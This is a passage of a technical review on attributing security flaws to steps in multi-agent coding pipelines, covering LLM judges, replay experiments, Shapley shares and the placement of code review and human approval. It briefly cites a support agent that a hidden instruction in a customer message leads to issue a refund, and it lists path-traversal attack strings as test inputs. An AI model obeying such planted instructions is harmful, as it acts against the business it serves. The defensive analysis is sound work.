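| Repeated runs (Ge and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-72B | 23.8% | 41.4% | 20 re-runs per failure |
| Trained on activations (*ReCast*) | Qwen3.5-27B | 45.4% | 33.3% | Labelled runs |
| Plain prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | Nothing |
| Plain prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | Nothing |

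The papers used slightly different sets of logs, so differences of a few points mean little. But a plain prompt to a 2026 model did about as well as any of the special methods, most of which used weaker models. The table doesn't show how much the special methods would add to a strong model. Even the best approach was wrong more than half the time on long logs.

### From failed tasks to silent flaws

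All of these tests start from a run that visibly failed. Who&When consists largely of questions that agents answer by searching the web, and the judge is told that the answer was wrong. An investigator can similarly tell the judge about a reported vulnerability, but a judge that tends to blame conspicuous errors will find none in the trace if the flaw caused no visible failure.

*Verifying the Verifiers* examines failures on a software-engineering benchmark, using a judge that can run code and tests as it investigates. The best version of the judge agreed with human labels almost as well as people agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.83 compared with 0.93). However, it decides only whether the agent or a defective task was to blame, and does not identify the responsible step. Letting a judge run code would make sense for vulnerabilities too. A judge of the file service could send the stranger's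 request itself, then repeat it on a version with the check added.

The second study by Bai and colleagues comes closest to a test on security flaws. It introduces a three-stage method, SAGE (Security Awareness Gap Evaluation), and applies it to the 95 silent flaws they had confirmed.

First, a judge (GPT-5.6 Sol) goes through the trace one turn at a time, where a turn is one message from an agent together with its tool calls. It sees only the task and the trace up to that point, with no description of the flaw, so it can't judge with hindsight. It scores the turn from 0 to 3 on each of four questions: whether the agent recognised the threat, named a suitable defence, tested that defence, and identified all the code that needed attention. It must support every score above 0 with an exact quotation from the trace. It also notes whether the turn offered a chance to address security.

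Next, a program compares successive versions of the code to find the change that introduced the vulnerability, if there was one. Finally, a fixed rule names the earliest turn that fits one of these descriptions:

- **Unaddressed requirement:** the agent had a chance to deal with the security requirement but neither recognised the threat nor named a defence.
- **Inadequate defence:** the agent named a defence against the flaw, and the finished code was still vulnerable.
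- **Defect in the code change:** the agent introduced the flaw while writing the code, and no turn fits the other two descriptions.

For the file service, SAGE would probably name the planner for leaving a requirement unaddressed, provided the judge accepted that the plan was a chance to deal with security. In 87 of the 95 cases, the task explicitly required repairing a named vulnerability. The employee asked for a file service without mentioning security, so somebody would have to write the requirement down before the judge could look for it.

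SAGE named a turn in 93 of the 95 cases. It classified 51 as unaddressed requirements, 37 as inadequate defences and 5 as defects in the code change. Some of the 37 may blame the wrong agent, because the rule counts a defence as inadequate whenever the finished code still has the flaw, whatever went wrong in between. For example, if the planner correctly listed "keep the path inside the reports folder" but the coder then compared the paths as plain text, the rule would name the planner even though its instruction was sound.

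No person labelled the turn where each flaw began, so the judge's accuracy can't be measured and compared with the Who&When results. Bai and colleagues instead measured consistency on 60 of the flaws. The judge scored each flaw three times. It identified a turn all three times for 57 flaws, and chose the same turn each time for 50 of those. In the 50 cases where both this judge and a second one, Claude Opus 5, produced an answer, they agreed on the exact turn in 39 and on the type of mistake in 46. If the other ten cases count as disagreements, they agreed on the turn in 65% of the sample.

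Some of this agreement was automatic, because all 22 flaws from the framework Aider came from runs with a single message, so there was only one turn to choose. Consistent answers can also be wrong. For flaws in code by GPT-5.5, SAGE named the same turn on every repetition in all ten cases where it always gave an answer. But on the simpler question of whether the vulnerable code was already in the original file, which a person did label, SAGE matched that person's label in only 10 of 16 cases.

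People also found parts of the task difficult. Two annotators separately looked for the change that introduced each flaw, or decided there was none, and agreed in 75% of cases. The method was least consistent when the record held only the final version of the code. The two judges agreed on the exact turn in one of those four cases, compared with 30 of 33 when the agent had changed the code once and the record showed that change. Four cases is a very small sample, but saving a copy of the code after every change takes little effort and would let an investigator match each change to the reasoning before it.

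For Bai and colleagues, the selected turn is the earliest point at which the trace shows security going wrong. They avoid calling it the cause, and they don't claim that a correction there would have prevented the flaw.

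## Finding the responsible step by re-running the pipeline

Only an experiment can show whether a correction at the selected turn would have prevented the flaw. An investigator restores the pipeline to its state just before that turn, changes the agent's action, lets the later agents run again and tests the service they produce. Because the models' output varies between runs, the investigator repeats the experiment and compares how often the flaw appears with and without the change.

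Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, avoid running the earlier agents again. They restart the system but answer each request with the recorded reply until the run reaches the chosen step. If a request differs from the record, the replay stops. From the chosen step onwards, the models and tools respond live. To redo the review of the file service, for example, the investigator would give the reviewer the recorded plan and code, and only the reviewer and the tester would produce new output.

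### Five ways to change a step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software for such experiments. It treats a run as the sequence

*τ* = [*s*<sub>0</sub>, (*a*<sub>1</sub>, *o*<sub>1</sub>), …, (*a<sub>n</sub>*, *o<sub>n</sub>*), *y*],

where *s*<sub>0</sub> is the starting state, *a<sub>k</sub>* the agent's action at step *k*, *o<sub>k</sub>* the result that a tool returned, and *y* a score for the outcome. For the file service, *y* could be 1 if the released service leaks files and 0 if it doesn't. The software offers five interventions:

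| Intervention | Change at step *k* | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | A new action by the same model from the same input | The planner writes another plan |
| Action | An action chosen by the investigator | The plan now lists the path check |
| Observation | A different tool result | The coder finds a secure invoice service instead of a vulnerable one |
| Context | Different input text | The reviewer's instructions mention security |
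| Policy | A different model from this step onwards | Another model reviews and tests the code |

An investigator who only resamples steps will miss the mistakes that a model makes most reliably. If the planner leaves out the path check every time, resampling the plan changes nothing, so the planner appears to have no effect, although a corrected plan might have prevented the flaw. Replacing a step with a chosen correction, as AgenTracer did to label its training runs, avoids this problem. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) also replaces individual steps and gives each one a causal responsibility score.

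### Why early steps seem to matter more

Shah's simplest method resamples one step at a time and estimates how often the bad outcome recurs. Suppose that in the file service, a resampled plan omits the path check with probability 0.3, and a resampled review misses the omission with probability 0.3. Suppose also that the coder always follows the plan, the tester never tries hostile file names, and a rejection always leads to a repair.

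| Step resampled | Agents that run again | Chance that the flaw ships | Fall from the original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | All four | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Coder | Coder, reviewer, tester | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Reviewer | Reviewer, tester | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Tester | Tester | 1.00 | 0 |

The coder's row is misleading because the coder writes the same vulnerable code every time, and the whole fall of 0.70 comes from the new review that follows. Resampling an early step also resamples every later step, so a harmless early step can seem important.

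Shah's remedy is to choose the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval entirely above zero. This is the point of commitment, the last step at which a new decision could still rescue the run. In the coding pipeline, it is the reviewer's step. In Shah's example, a support agent reads a customer message with a hidden instruction, decides to give a refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The point of commitment is the decision, and issuing the refund only carries it out.

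The rule shares some drawbacks with the last-missed-chance rule. It passes over the planner, even though a new plan prevents the flaw more often than a new review does. Its result also depends on the number of repetitions. If the tester tried a hostile file name once in a hundred runs, 20 repetitions would probably miss the effect, but a few thousand would reveal it and move the point of commitment from the reviewer to the tester.

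A cleaner comparison would use the same randomness in all the later steps. Shah leaves this for future work because it is difficult once the agents are reading different texts. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) takes a related approach, considering only alternatives whose random factors are consistent with the observed run.

### Dividing the effect between planner and reviewer

The planner and the reviewer had to fail together for the flaw to ship, so it makes sense to ask for their shares. Let *v*(*S*) be the probability that the flaw ships if the steps in *S* keep their recorded actions and the others run again. With the same probabilities as before, and the coder simply carrying out whatever plan it gets:

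- *v*(both kept) = 1
- *v*(only the planner's step kept) = 0.3
- *v*(only the reviewer's step kept) = 0.3
- *v*(neither kept) = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

If the reviewer's mistake stays in place, keeping the planner's recorded plan instead of drawing a new one raises the probability that the flaw ships from 0.3 to 1, a difference of 0.7. Keeping the reviewer's recorded output has the same effect if the planner's mistake stays in place. The two effects add up to 1.4, which is more than the total probability of 1, because each includes the part that needs both mistakes.

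The Shapley value avoids this by adding the recorded steps one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one contributes. If the planner's step comes first, it raises the probability from 0.09 to 0.3, a contribution of 0.21. If it comes second, it raises the probability from 0.3 to 1, a contribution of 0.7. Its share is therefore

*φ*<sub>planner</sub> = ½ (0.21 + 0.7) = 0.455.

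The reviewer's share is the same, and the two add up to 0.91. The other 0.09 is the chance that an entirely new run would also ship the flaw, so it belongs to neither step. These shares divide a fixed total, unlike degrees of responsibility, which were 1 for both agents.

The shares still depend on some of the investigator's choices, such as whether to count the coder as a separate contributor. If the coder is counted separately and its recorded code stays in place, a better plan can't help, because the code no longer responds to the plan. With three contributors, the same calculation gives the planner and the coder 0.187 each and the reviewer 0.537. The planner's share has fallen by more than half, although the pipeline is the same.

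A step's share of responsibility also depends on what the step is compared with. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes using Shapley values for successful runs, treating a missing agent as one that does nothing or follows a fixed baseline. In the file service, a reviewer that approved the code did no more harm than having no reviewer, so its share would be zero by that comparison. Resampling gives it 0.455 because it compares the approval with what the same reviewer usually does.

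The calculation also assumed that the two agents' mistakes are independent. If they share a model and each overlooks an omission whenever the other does, the chance that both fail again is 0.3 instead of 0.09. Each agent's share drops to 0.35, and more of the blame falls on whatever they have in common.

So far, the evidence for Shah's software comes only from artificial cases with known answers. In one three-step case, the one-at-a-time method correctly identified the middle step as responsible. The other case had the same structure and probabilities as the planner and reviewer example above, plus an irrelevant third step. The software estimated shares of 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, with a sum of 0.909. These tests show that the arithmetic works, but not that the method finds the cause when real agents fail.

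### Editing a suspected step

Ma and colleagues tested interventions on real agents with *DoVer*, which treats each diagnosis as a guess to check. A model splits a failed run into separate attempts, suggests a faulty step in each, and writes a correction to the plan or to an instruction from the lead agent. The system then tests each correction three times by resuming the run from a saved checkpoint with the correction in place.

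| Tasks | Attempts corrected | Runs that then succeeded | Diagnosis supported | Partly supported | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus (mathematics) | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

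A diagnosis counted as supported if at least two of the three runs succeeded. It counted as refuted if the agents carried out the correction in at least two runs and still made little or no progress. One refuted diagnosis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to open it again changed nothing.

Most of the inconclusive cases arose because the agents didn't do what the correction asked. One instruction was to jump to the bottom of an article, but the browsing agent could only scroll a page at a time. After Ma and colleagues added a tool for this and improved the handling of PDF files, three previously inconclusive cases became solvable. The same problem could occur with the file service. If the investigator adds the path check to the plan and the coder ignores it, the flaw will return, but that doesn't show that the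 planner wasn't responsible.

Some of the successful runs may have been luck. To measure this, Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, added a control in which the agent's original action stays the same. They used 62 failures from a simulated back office of an online shop and asked 13 models to name one step in each and write a better action for it. If *Y*(*t*, *a*) is 1 when a run succeeds after action *a* at step *t*, and 0 otherwise, the score for a replacement *a*′ is

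mean of *Y*(*t*, *a*′) − mean of *Y*(*t*, *a<sub>t</sub>*),

with five runs for each mean. The control made a large difference. When the researchers chose steps at random and changed nothing, 27.7% of the runs succeeded anyway. The best model's replacements raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control. In one case, a model corrected the amount of a refund just before the step that most other models had chosen. None of the five runs with the correction succeeded, compared with three of the five without it.

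Canale and Soulis point out that the best place to repair a failure may not be where it began. In the file service, forcing the tester to try a hostile file name might prevent the release every time, but the tester would still not be the source of the flaw.

### Re-execution and the human labels

Chen and colleagues measured how much re-running a pipeline adds to reading its record. Their method first reads a TraceElephant trace and proposes up to three suspected steps. It then replays the run to each one, edits the input so that the agent should avoid the mistake, and observes the next three steps. With GPT-4o, this raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% and agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%. The gain in step accuracy is six or seven of the 220 runs.

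This may not be the limit of what re-running can do, for at least two reasons. First, the method never runs the task to the end, because Chen and colleagues found that many failures came from the system's design and persisted even after a correction. It therefore tests whether the agents behave better for a while, not whether the failure disappears. Second, the human labels came from reading traces, so an experiment that correctly identified a cause could still count as wrong.

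### Shares from a single run

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calculates Shapley-style shares without re-running anything. For each part of the final answer that earns or loses points, a language model traces the content back through the messages to the agents that supplied it. The method then finds the smallest groups of agents whose content is enough to produce that part. If there is only one such group, its members share the credit equally, and an agent that only rephrased something gets none.

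In a test on 50 medical questions with three agents, this method needed about 14 model calls per question, compared with 96 for exact Shapley values. The two rankings of the agents had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 means identical rankings. A language model that estimated the shares directly reached 0.48. But unlike agents in a pipeline, the agents in this test worked on separate parts of the question and didn't build on each other's work.

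The method seems poorly suited to the file service because it traces content that is present, and the flaw is a missing check that no agent mentioned. The reviewer wrote only "Both tasks are complete. Approved.", which adds nothing to the code, so the reviewer's share would probably be close to zero. Jiang and colleagues found a similar problem in other workflows, where an agent that contributed little content could still ruin the result. They also list, among the method's recurring errors, cases in which several agents together failed to meet a requirement.

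### Reproducing the original conditions

All methods that re-run agents rely on the replay behaving like the original pipeline, which is hard to guarantee. Hosted models can give different answers to the same input even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. When Luan and colleagues reran 536 failed web tasks from the beginning at that setting, the same failure recurred 68% of the time. It recurred 81% of the time when they kept the recorded steps up to the failure. Of 54 successful runs, 39 failed at least once in three reruns.

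More repetitions help, but it takes a fairly large number of them. If 6 of 20 re-runs produce a vulnerable service, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 15% to 52%. For two successes in three runs, the threshold in *DoVer*, the interval is 21% to 94%.

Re-running a step also requires restoring the software around the model to its earlier state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. The saved states had the same hashes as the originals, yet the restored runs differed from the live ones in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The restored copies all agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The snapshots had left out the position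 of the random-number generator, and restoring it removed every difference. The final results were the same throughout, but the test did not include a model, which might have reacted to the differences.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, had similar trouble replaying 71 failed runs in a simulated set of apps. Under the documented settings, 42 replays matched the record, compared with 68 when the researchers reset the random-number generator before each interaction. Most of the mismatches were only differences in printed text, such as login tokens. When the researchers compared only the databases and test results, 66 and 70 replays matched, respectively.

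Replaying the run without changes first is a sensible precaution. *VERSE* (2026) replays recorded runs of coding agents and inserts a fault into a successful run only after that run has solved its task again. For the file service, the unmodified replay should produce the same vulnerable code up to the chosen step.

That precaution can't help if the provider has retired the coder's model, and using its successor may give a misleading answer. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) took failed runs by a small model on simulated household tasks and chose a repair for each by testing several candidates. Repairs chosen by testing on a larger model from the same family raised the small model's chance of success by 0.25 less than repairs chosen with its own runs. When they tested on the small model's successor, which had one more round of training, the loss was 0.55 to 0.60. Repairs chosen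 with the small model's own runs beat random choices by only about 0.71, so using the successor lost most of the benefit. The study concerns repairs, not causes, but the same difficulty applies because a newer planner may include the path check every time. A company that runs an open model can keep a copy of it, but a customer of a hosted model depends on the provider to keep it available.

Tools with lasting effects are another obstacle. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) discusses an agent that renamed an account in a shared system, and notes that restoring the agent's state would not undo the change. Outside services can also respond differently the second time. In one replay by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia refused a request it had answered in the original run. Coding agents are easier to isolate than most because they mainly change files, so the investigator can give each re-run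 a fresh copy of the repository. Any tool that sends messages, changes a live database or publishes a package needs a simulated replacement.

Re-running the pipeline can take a lot of computation. Calculating exact Shapley values for the four steps of the file service requires results for 16 combinations. The original run supplies one, and repeating each of the other 15 combinations 20 times takes 300 re-runs. A trace with 60 steps has more than a billion billion combinations, so Shah's software samples some of the possible orders instead. Even for simpler before-and-after comparisons, *MASIF* (2026) describes replaying every trace as "prohibitively costly" and uses 50 successful and 50 failed traces for each system. An investigator can avoid many re-runs by treating each role as a single contributor and testing only the steps that a judge has shortlisted.

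### An attack as the outcome measure

None of these experiments replayed a pipeline that had released a hidden vulnerability. They measured whether an answer was right or a task succeeded, which would not reveal silent flaws like those Bai and colleagues collected. The investigator needs a test that attacks each new service, and errors in that test become errors in the result. Shah recommends fixed rules over a language model's opinion for the same reason.

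For the file service, the investigator should try the stranger's request, `../../etc/passwd`, as well as longer paths, full paths such as `/etc/passwd`, and neighbouring folders with similar names. The stranger's request alone could miss vulnerable services. Some of the new services may contain the weak filter from MITRE's example, which removes only the first "../". The request then leads to `/srv/etc/passwd`, which doesn't exist, so the service appears secure. If 6 of 20 services have no check, 6 have the weak filter and 8 have a working check, an investigator who tried only the stranger's request would count 30% as vulnerable when the true figure is 60%.

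The test must also request an ordinary report, because a service that returns nothing can't leak anything. The new services may also use different addresses or parameter names, which would keep the attack from reaching the relevant code. Specifying the same interface in advance for runs with and without the change avoids this.

### From causal share to fault

Even a precise share doesn't account for what an agent was supposed to do. Two reviewers that would each notice the missing path check in 70% of re-runs have the same share of 0.455, even if one was instructed to look for vulnerabilities and the other only to check completeness.

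The people involved receive a share of the responsibility only if the investigator also varies their decisions, for example by adding the missing restriction to the employee's request and re-running the whole pipeline several times. The results would show how much difference the restriction makes, but not whether it was the employee's job to write it.

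## Where to place checks and human approval

A company that wants someone to check for missing security requirements also has to decide when to do it. A plan is quick to check because it is short, and adding a task to it takes almost no work. But checking the plan can't catch mistakes the coder makes later.

### Seven points in the pipeline

The table lists seven points at which the company could check the file service, assuming that the pipeline also has a designer.

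| Point | What a check could find | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task statement | The request doesn't say which files users may read | Everything the agents do later | A few minutes from someone who knows how people will use the service |
| Plan | No task keeps the path inside the reports folder | A coder that ignores or misreads the plan | One short text to read per run |
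| Design | A function that accepts any file name, or an extra settings file with debugging switched on | Mistakes in the code that carries out the design | A longer and more technical text to read |
| Code change | The user's text reaches the disk unchecked | Company rules that nobody wrote down | A model call or a developer's time per change, plus false alarms |
| Tests | The service returns a file from outside the folder | Any attack that nobody tried | Writing the attacks and running the service in isolation |
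| Merge | Somebody changed the code after the review | Flaws that every earlier check missed | Waiting for an approver |
| Release | A network setting opens an internal service to the internet | Flaws that nobody can see from outside | The most rework if the check fails |

Checks at the merge and the release can catch flaws that an earlier code review misses, because some flaws appear only when several changes come together. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) describe this problem at Airbnb, where they work. One change adds vulnerable code behind a feature flag, a setting that keeps new code switched off, and a later change turns the flag on. Neither change creates the vulnerability by itself, so a reviewer who sees only one of them might approve it.

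### Comparing an early check with a late one

In the first study by Bai and colleagues, 87 of the 115 multi-agent flaws began in the plan or the design. Suppose a check of plans and designs catches a share *p* of those 87, and a check of the finished change catches a share *f* of all 115. The early check removes 87*p* flaws and the late check removes 115*f*, so the early check removes more if

*p* > (115 / 87) × *f* ≈ 1.32*f*.

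The early check cannot catch the 28 flaws that begin later. To remove more flaws than the late check, it needs a catch rate for flaws in plans and designs that is about a third higher than the late check's rate for all flaws. If the late check catches half of all flaws, the early check has to catch more than 66% of those in plans and designs. If the late check catches more than 76%, even a perfect early check removes fewer flaws.

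Both *p* and *f* are unknown for these flaws. In studies of other collections of vulnerabilities, AI reviewers of code changes caught between 17.5% and 81.5%. If review catches 17.5%, an early check would need to catch only 23% of the flaws in plans and designs to do better, but if review catches 81.5%, an early check could not do better. None of these studies measured how often a check of the plan catches a missing requirement.

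The figure of 87 may also make early checks look too promising. The researchers already knew about each flaw when they searched for its origin, but someone who checks a plan before the code exists doesn't have that knowledge.

Bai and colleagues recommend moving checks to the stages where flaws first arise, but did not test this. Checking early can also save work, whatever the values of *p* and *f*. If the company discovers the missing task only after the tests, it may have to repeat the coding, review and testing. An early check could therefore be worth having even if it removed somewhat fewer flaws than a late one.

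### Writing the requirement down

The easiest measure is to add a security requirement to the request or the plan. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites an experiment with 360 controlled runs that varied the harness, the model and the user's prompt. Small changes to the prompt reduced security problems more than any other measure in the experiment. The general security reminder that Sun and colleagues tested also helped, although agents still copied some flaws from existing code.

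Stating a requirement doesn't ensure that the agents meet it. In the second study by Bai and colleagues, 87 of the 95 silent flaws occurred in tasks that named the vulnerability to repair.

Later agents can check a specific requirement more easily than a general reminder. A tester can turn "The service must refuse any path outside `/srv/reports`" into a pass-or-fail test, whereas "Follow security best practices" gives it nothing in particular to try. The request is also the best place for rules that no agent could work out, such as whether every employee may read every report. If nobody had said that the salary report was confidential, even a reviewer who knew path traversal well would approve a service that showed it to the whole company.

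### Security reviewers for code changes

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri tested AI reviewers on vulnerabilities in Airbnb's code that outside researchers, hired testers and the company's engineers had reported. They traced 40 of these vulnerabilities to the pull requests that introduced them. The reviewing agent received the pull request, access to the repository and the instructions Airbnb uses in production, but no hint that anything was wrong.

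In a second test with 49 vulnerabilities, the agent audited the repository as it was just before the repair. In both tests, GPT-5.5 judged whether acting on the agent's findings would have largely removed the known flaw.

| Reviewing model | Flaws found in the pull request | Flaws found in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

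The samples are small. GPT-5.5's 52.5% is 21 of 40, with a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 67%. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on pull requests was statistically significant.

The review records help explain the low scores. Opus 4.7 opened no files for 12 of the 40 pull requests and reported nothing. These were mostly small changes, such as a new parameter or feature flag, and according to Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, missing access checks often enter through such changes. Sonnet 4.6 sometimes found an access check in neighbouring code and treated it as also covering the code under review. A reviewer of the file service could make the same mistake if it found a path check in the invoice service.

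Airbnb's instructions for pull requests may also have discouraged the agents, which had to limit their review to problems the change had introduced and miss a theoretical issue rather than report a doubtful one. The audit instructions required a systematic search and included examples of vulnerabilities common at the company. All three models made about twice as many tool calls in the audit. For the audit, they also received a list of files to examine, which may have made the task easier, so the instructions may not be the reason for the higher scores.

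Security products do not always improve on a general coding agent. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol caught 55.8% of vulnerabilities when run in a general harness and 47.5% when run in OpenAI's Codex Security, mostly because it more often reported no findings in Codex Security. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Claude Opus 5.5's detection rate from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 changes it completed. It also raised the median cost per change from $0.35 to $3.65 and the average number of findings from 2.5 to 8.4.

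The price of a review is a poor guide to its quality. GPT-6 Luna cost about two cents per change and found 55.5% of the vulnerabilities, while MiniMax M3 cost $3.33 and found 32.5%. Detection also varied by type of flaw, with the eight models finding an average of 73.1% of memory-safety flaws but only 51.5% of logic errors. A missing path check is probably closer to a logic error.

The reviewer can also use a different model from the coder, but the only controlled comparison here, by Xiang and colleagues, tested ordinary correctness rather than security. Its results depended on which model reviewed which. Having Claude review GPT-5.5's programs raised the cost per problem from $0.19 to $0.44 and the time from 39 to 112 seconds.

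### The cost of false alarms

Neither the Airbnb study nor the one by Yang and colleagues measured false alarms. A finding that matches no known vulnerability may still describe a real one that nobody has reported. But Yang and colleagues also asked the agents to review the same changes with the later repair included. Depending on the model, 60% to 97% of these reviews still contained at least one finding. A company that blocked every change with a finding would have blocked most of the repaired ones.

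Even a modest rate of false alarms is a burden when flaws are rare. Suppose 26 of every 1,000 changes contain a silent flaw, about the rate in the second study by Bai and colleagues. Suppose a reviewer catches 75% of these and wrongly flags 20% of the sound changes. The reviewer would flag about 20 flawed changes and 195 sound ones, so only about one alarm in 11 would be real. The 20% may be too low, since the reviewer in Zhou's astrophysics pipeline rejected 40 of 69 correct changes.

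The people who have to read the reports may eventually give up. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the open-source project curl closed its bug bounty, which paid outsiders for finding vulnerabilities, after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. The paper also describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including some explicitly assigned to refute such reports, all agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular vulnerability. A single practical test showed that the vulnerability did not exist.

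A reviewer can also reject a flawed change for the wrong reason. In an example from *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026), a reviewer blocked a change because of how it displayed secret data in the browser. The actual vulnerability was that the code never checked who owned the data. Fixing the display problem would have left this vulnerability in place.

### Fixed rules and real attacks

A static analyser looks for known patterns in code without running it. It uses little enough compute to run on every change, but it depends on someone having written a rule for the flaw. In *Broken by Default*, the analyser CodeQL flagged none of 90 pieces of code with formally proven vulnerabilities, although the models that had written the code recognised most of the vulnerabilities when reviewing it.

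In three of the Airbnb audits, GPT-5.5 read a file containing a well-known unsafe call for loading data and reported nothing. A simple rule that searches for that call would flag every match.

The first study by Bai and colleagues can't show how many flaws static analysis misses, because the researchers selected their cases with Bandit and a pattern-based score. About a third of the results these tools flagged were false alarms. Bai and colleagues suggest rules that replace dangerous calls with safe ones before anyone accepts a change. Such rules would help when an agent left a dangerous call in place, but not in the file service, where the flaw is a missing check.

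A successful attack on the running service is the clearest evidence of a flaw. If the tester requests `../../etc/passwd` and receives the file, the flaw is real. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* applies the same principle to bug reports, requiring an AI assistant that finds a non-trivial bug to try to demonstrate it, and to stop if the bug turns out not to be real. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the service has no flaw.

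### Two checks with the same blind spot

A company can use both an early and a late check, but their combined effect depends on whether they miss the same flaws. If each check catches half of the flaws within its range, the early check removes 43.5 of the 115 flaws on average and leaves 71.5. If the late check still catches half of those, about 36 flaws reach the release.

If the late check misses exactly the plan and design flaws that the early check missed, it removes only 14 more flaws, half of the 28 introduced later. Then 57.5 flaws reach the release, the same number as with the late check alone.

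The useful measure of an additional check is therefore the share it finds of the flaws that earlier checks missed. In the results from Yang and colleagues, the Defending Code harness found 81.5% of all 260 vulnerabilities, but only 31 (46%) of the 68 that a plain review by the same model had missed. Both reviews missed the other 37. If their misses had been unrelated, only about 13 would have been missed by both.

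Models from different companies still missed many of the same vulnerabilities. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and GLM 5.3 missed 58, 63 and 67 of the 265 vulnerabilities. If their misses had been unrelated, all three would have missed only three or four of the same vulnerabilities, but they missed 27. The other five models together found just four of those 27. Yang and colleagues can't say whether the remaining 23 were difficult to find, the models had learned from similar data, or the judge's standards were too strict.

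*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) also reports diminishing returns from repeated AI readings of the same code. This weakens the argument in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that coding agents can replace human inspection. That paper acknowledges that a model may overlook the kinds of flaw it tends to write, and proposes requiring several agents, perhaps with different models, to all approve a change before it goes ahead. Requiring unanimity would also increase false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly flag 20% of sound changes, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they block 49% of sound changes.

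Adding a different kind of check, such as an attack test, may catch more flaws than adding another reviewer. A misleading comment in the code can fool a reviewer, but it doesn't change what the service returns to an attacker. If the same model reviews the code and chooses the attacks, and it doesn't think of path traversal, both checks would miss that flaw.

### What human reviewers add

Human reviewers might catch what the models overlook, but none of these studies measured how many vulnerabilities reviewers find in agent-written changes. The 265 changes that Yang and colleagues collected don't provide that number, because the projects had merged all of them, so any flaws that reviewers stopped are missing.

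*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent received an average of 3.6 human reviews but only 0.43 requests for changes. Pull requests from Claude Code waited a median of 12.6 hours for their first human review. The comparison is rough because the review records covered only 5.4% to 51.2% of pull requests, depending on the agent. Still, the delay is substantial for a pipeline whose AI reviewer answers within minutes.

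Reviewers may also be too trusting. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, 2026) found that they responded more neutrally or positively to AI-generated pull requests than to human ones, although the AI-generated code contained more redundancy. This suggests that tidy-looking code can be approved despite underlying problems, though a friendly comment doesn't prove that the reviewer missed anything.

### Rules that require a person

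The Linux kernel's policy makes the person who submits code fully responsible for it. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* traces the policy to a 2025 meeting where maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code and add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the contributor's right to submit the code. An AI agent may not add this line. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* adds that contributors should understand their entire submission and be ready to answer reviewers' comments.

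The Linux kernel project has been less certain about recording which AI tool was used. Its original "Assisted-by" tag named the agent and the exact version of the model. In July 2026 the developer Jeff Layton proposed removing the tag, arguing that not everyone used it, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that the reason for collecting the information was unclear. Pinchart (2026), in *Re: Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, replied that the guidelines still required disclosure and that the page on AI assistants should continue to mention it. A later version of the documentation called for only the general word "LLM", and the page now has no section on attribution. An investigator can still find the responsible person, but may not learn which model wrote the code.

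Bhave and colleagues explain that Idaho National Laboratory requires an independent human reviewer to verify its simulation software, and no AI system can take that reviewer's place. AI reviewers may improve a submission before the person reads it, but the human author remains fully accountable. The software has to meet a nuclear industry quality standard, which justifies more review than a company might accept for an internal file service. Bhave and colleagues also warn that agents can produce code faster than people can review it, and they treat code that adds volume without benefit as a defect.

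Amazon may have started requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted code changes after its shopping site failed several times in one week in March 2026. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers now needed this approval. One of the failures lasted six hours and blocked checkout and account access for millions of customers, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a series of incidents.

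Amazon disputes much of this account. It told Fortune (2026) that it had no such approval requirement, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. The outages were real and harmed customers, but it has not been established that agent-written code caused them. A company also notices an outage at once, unlike a silent flaw.

### Approval without control

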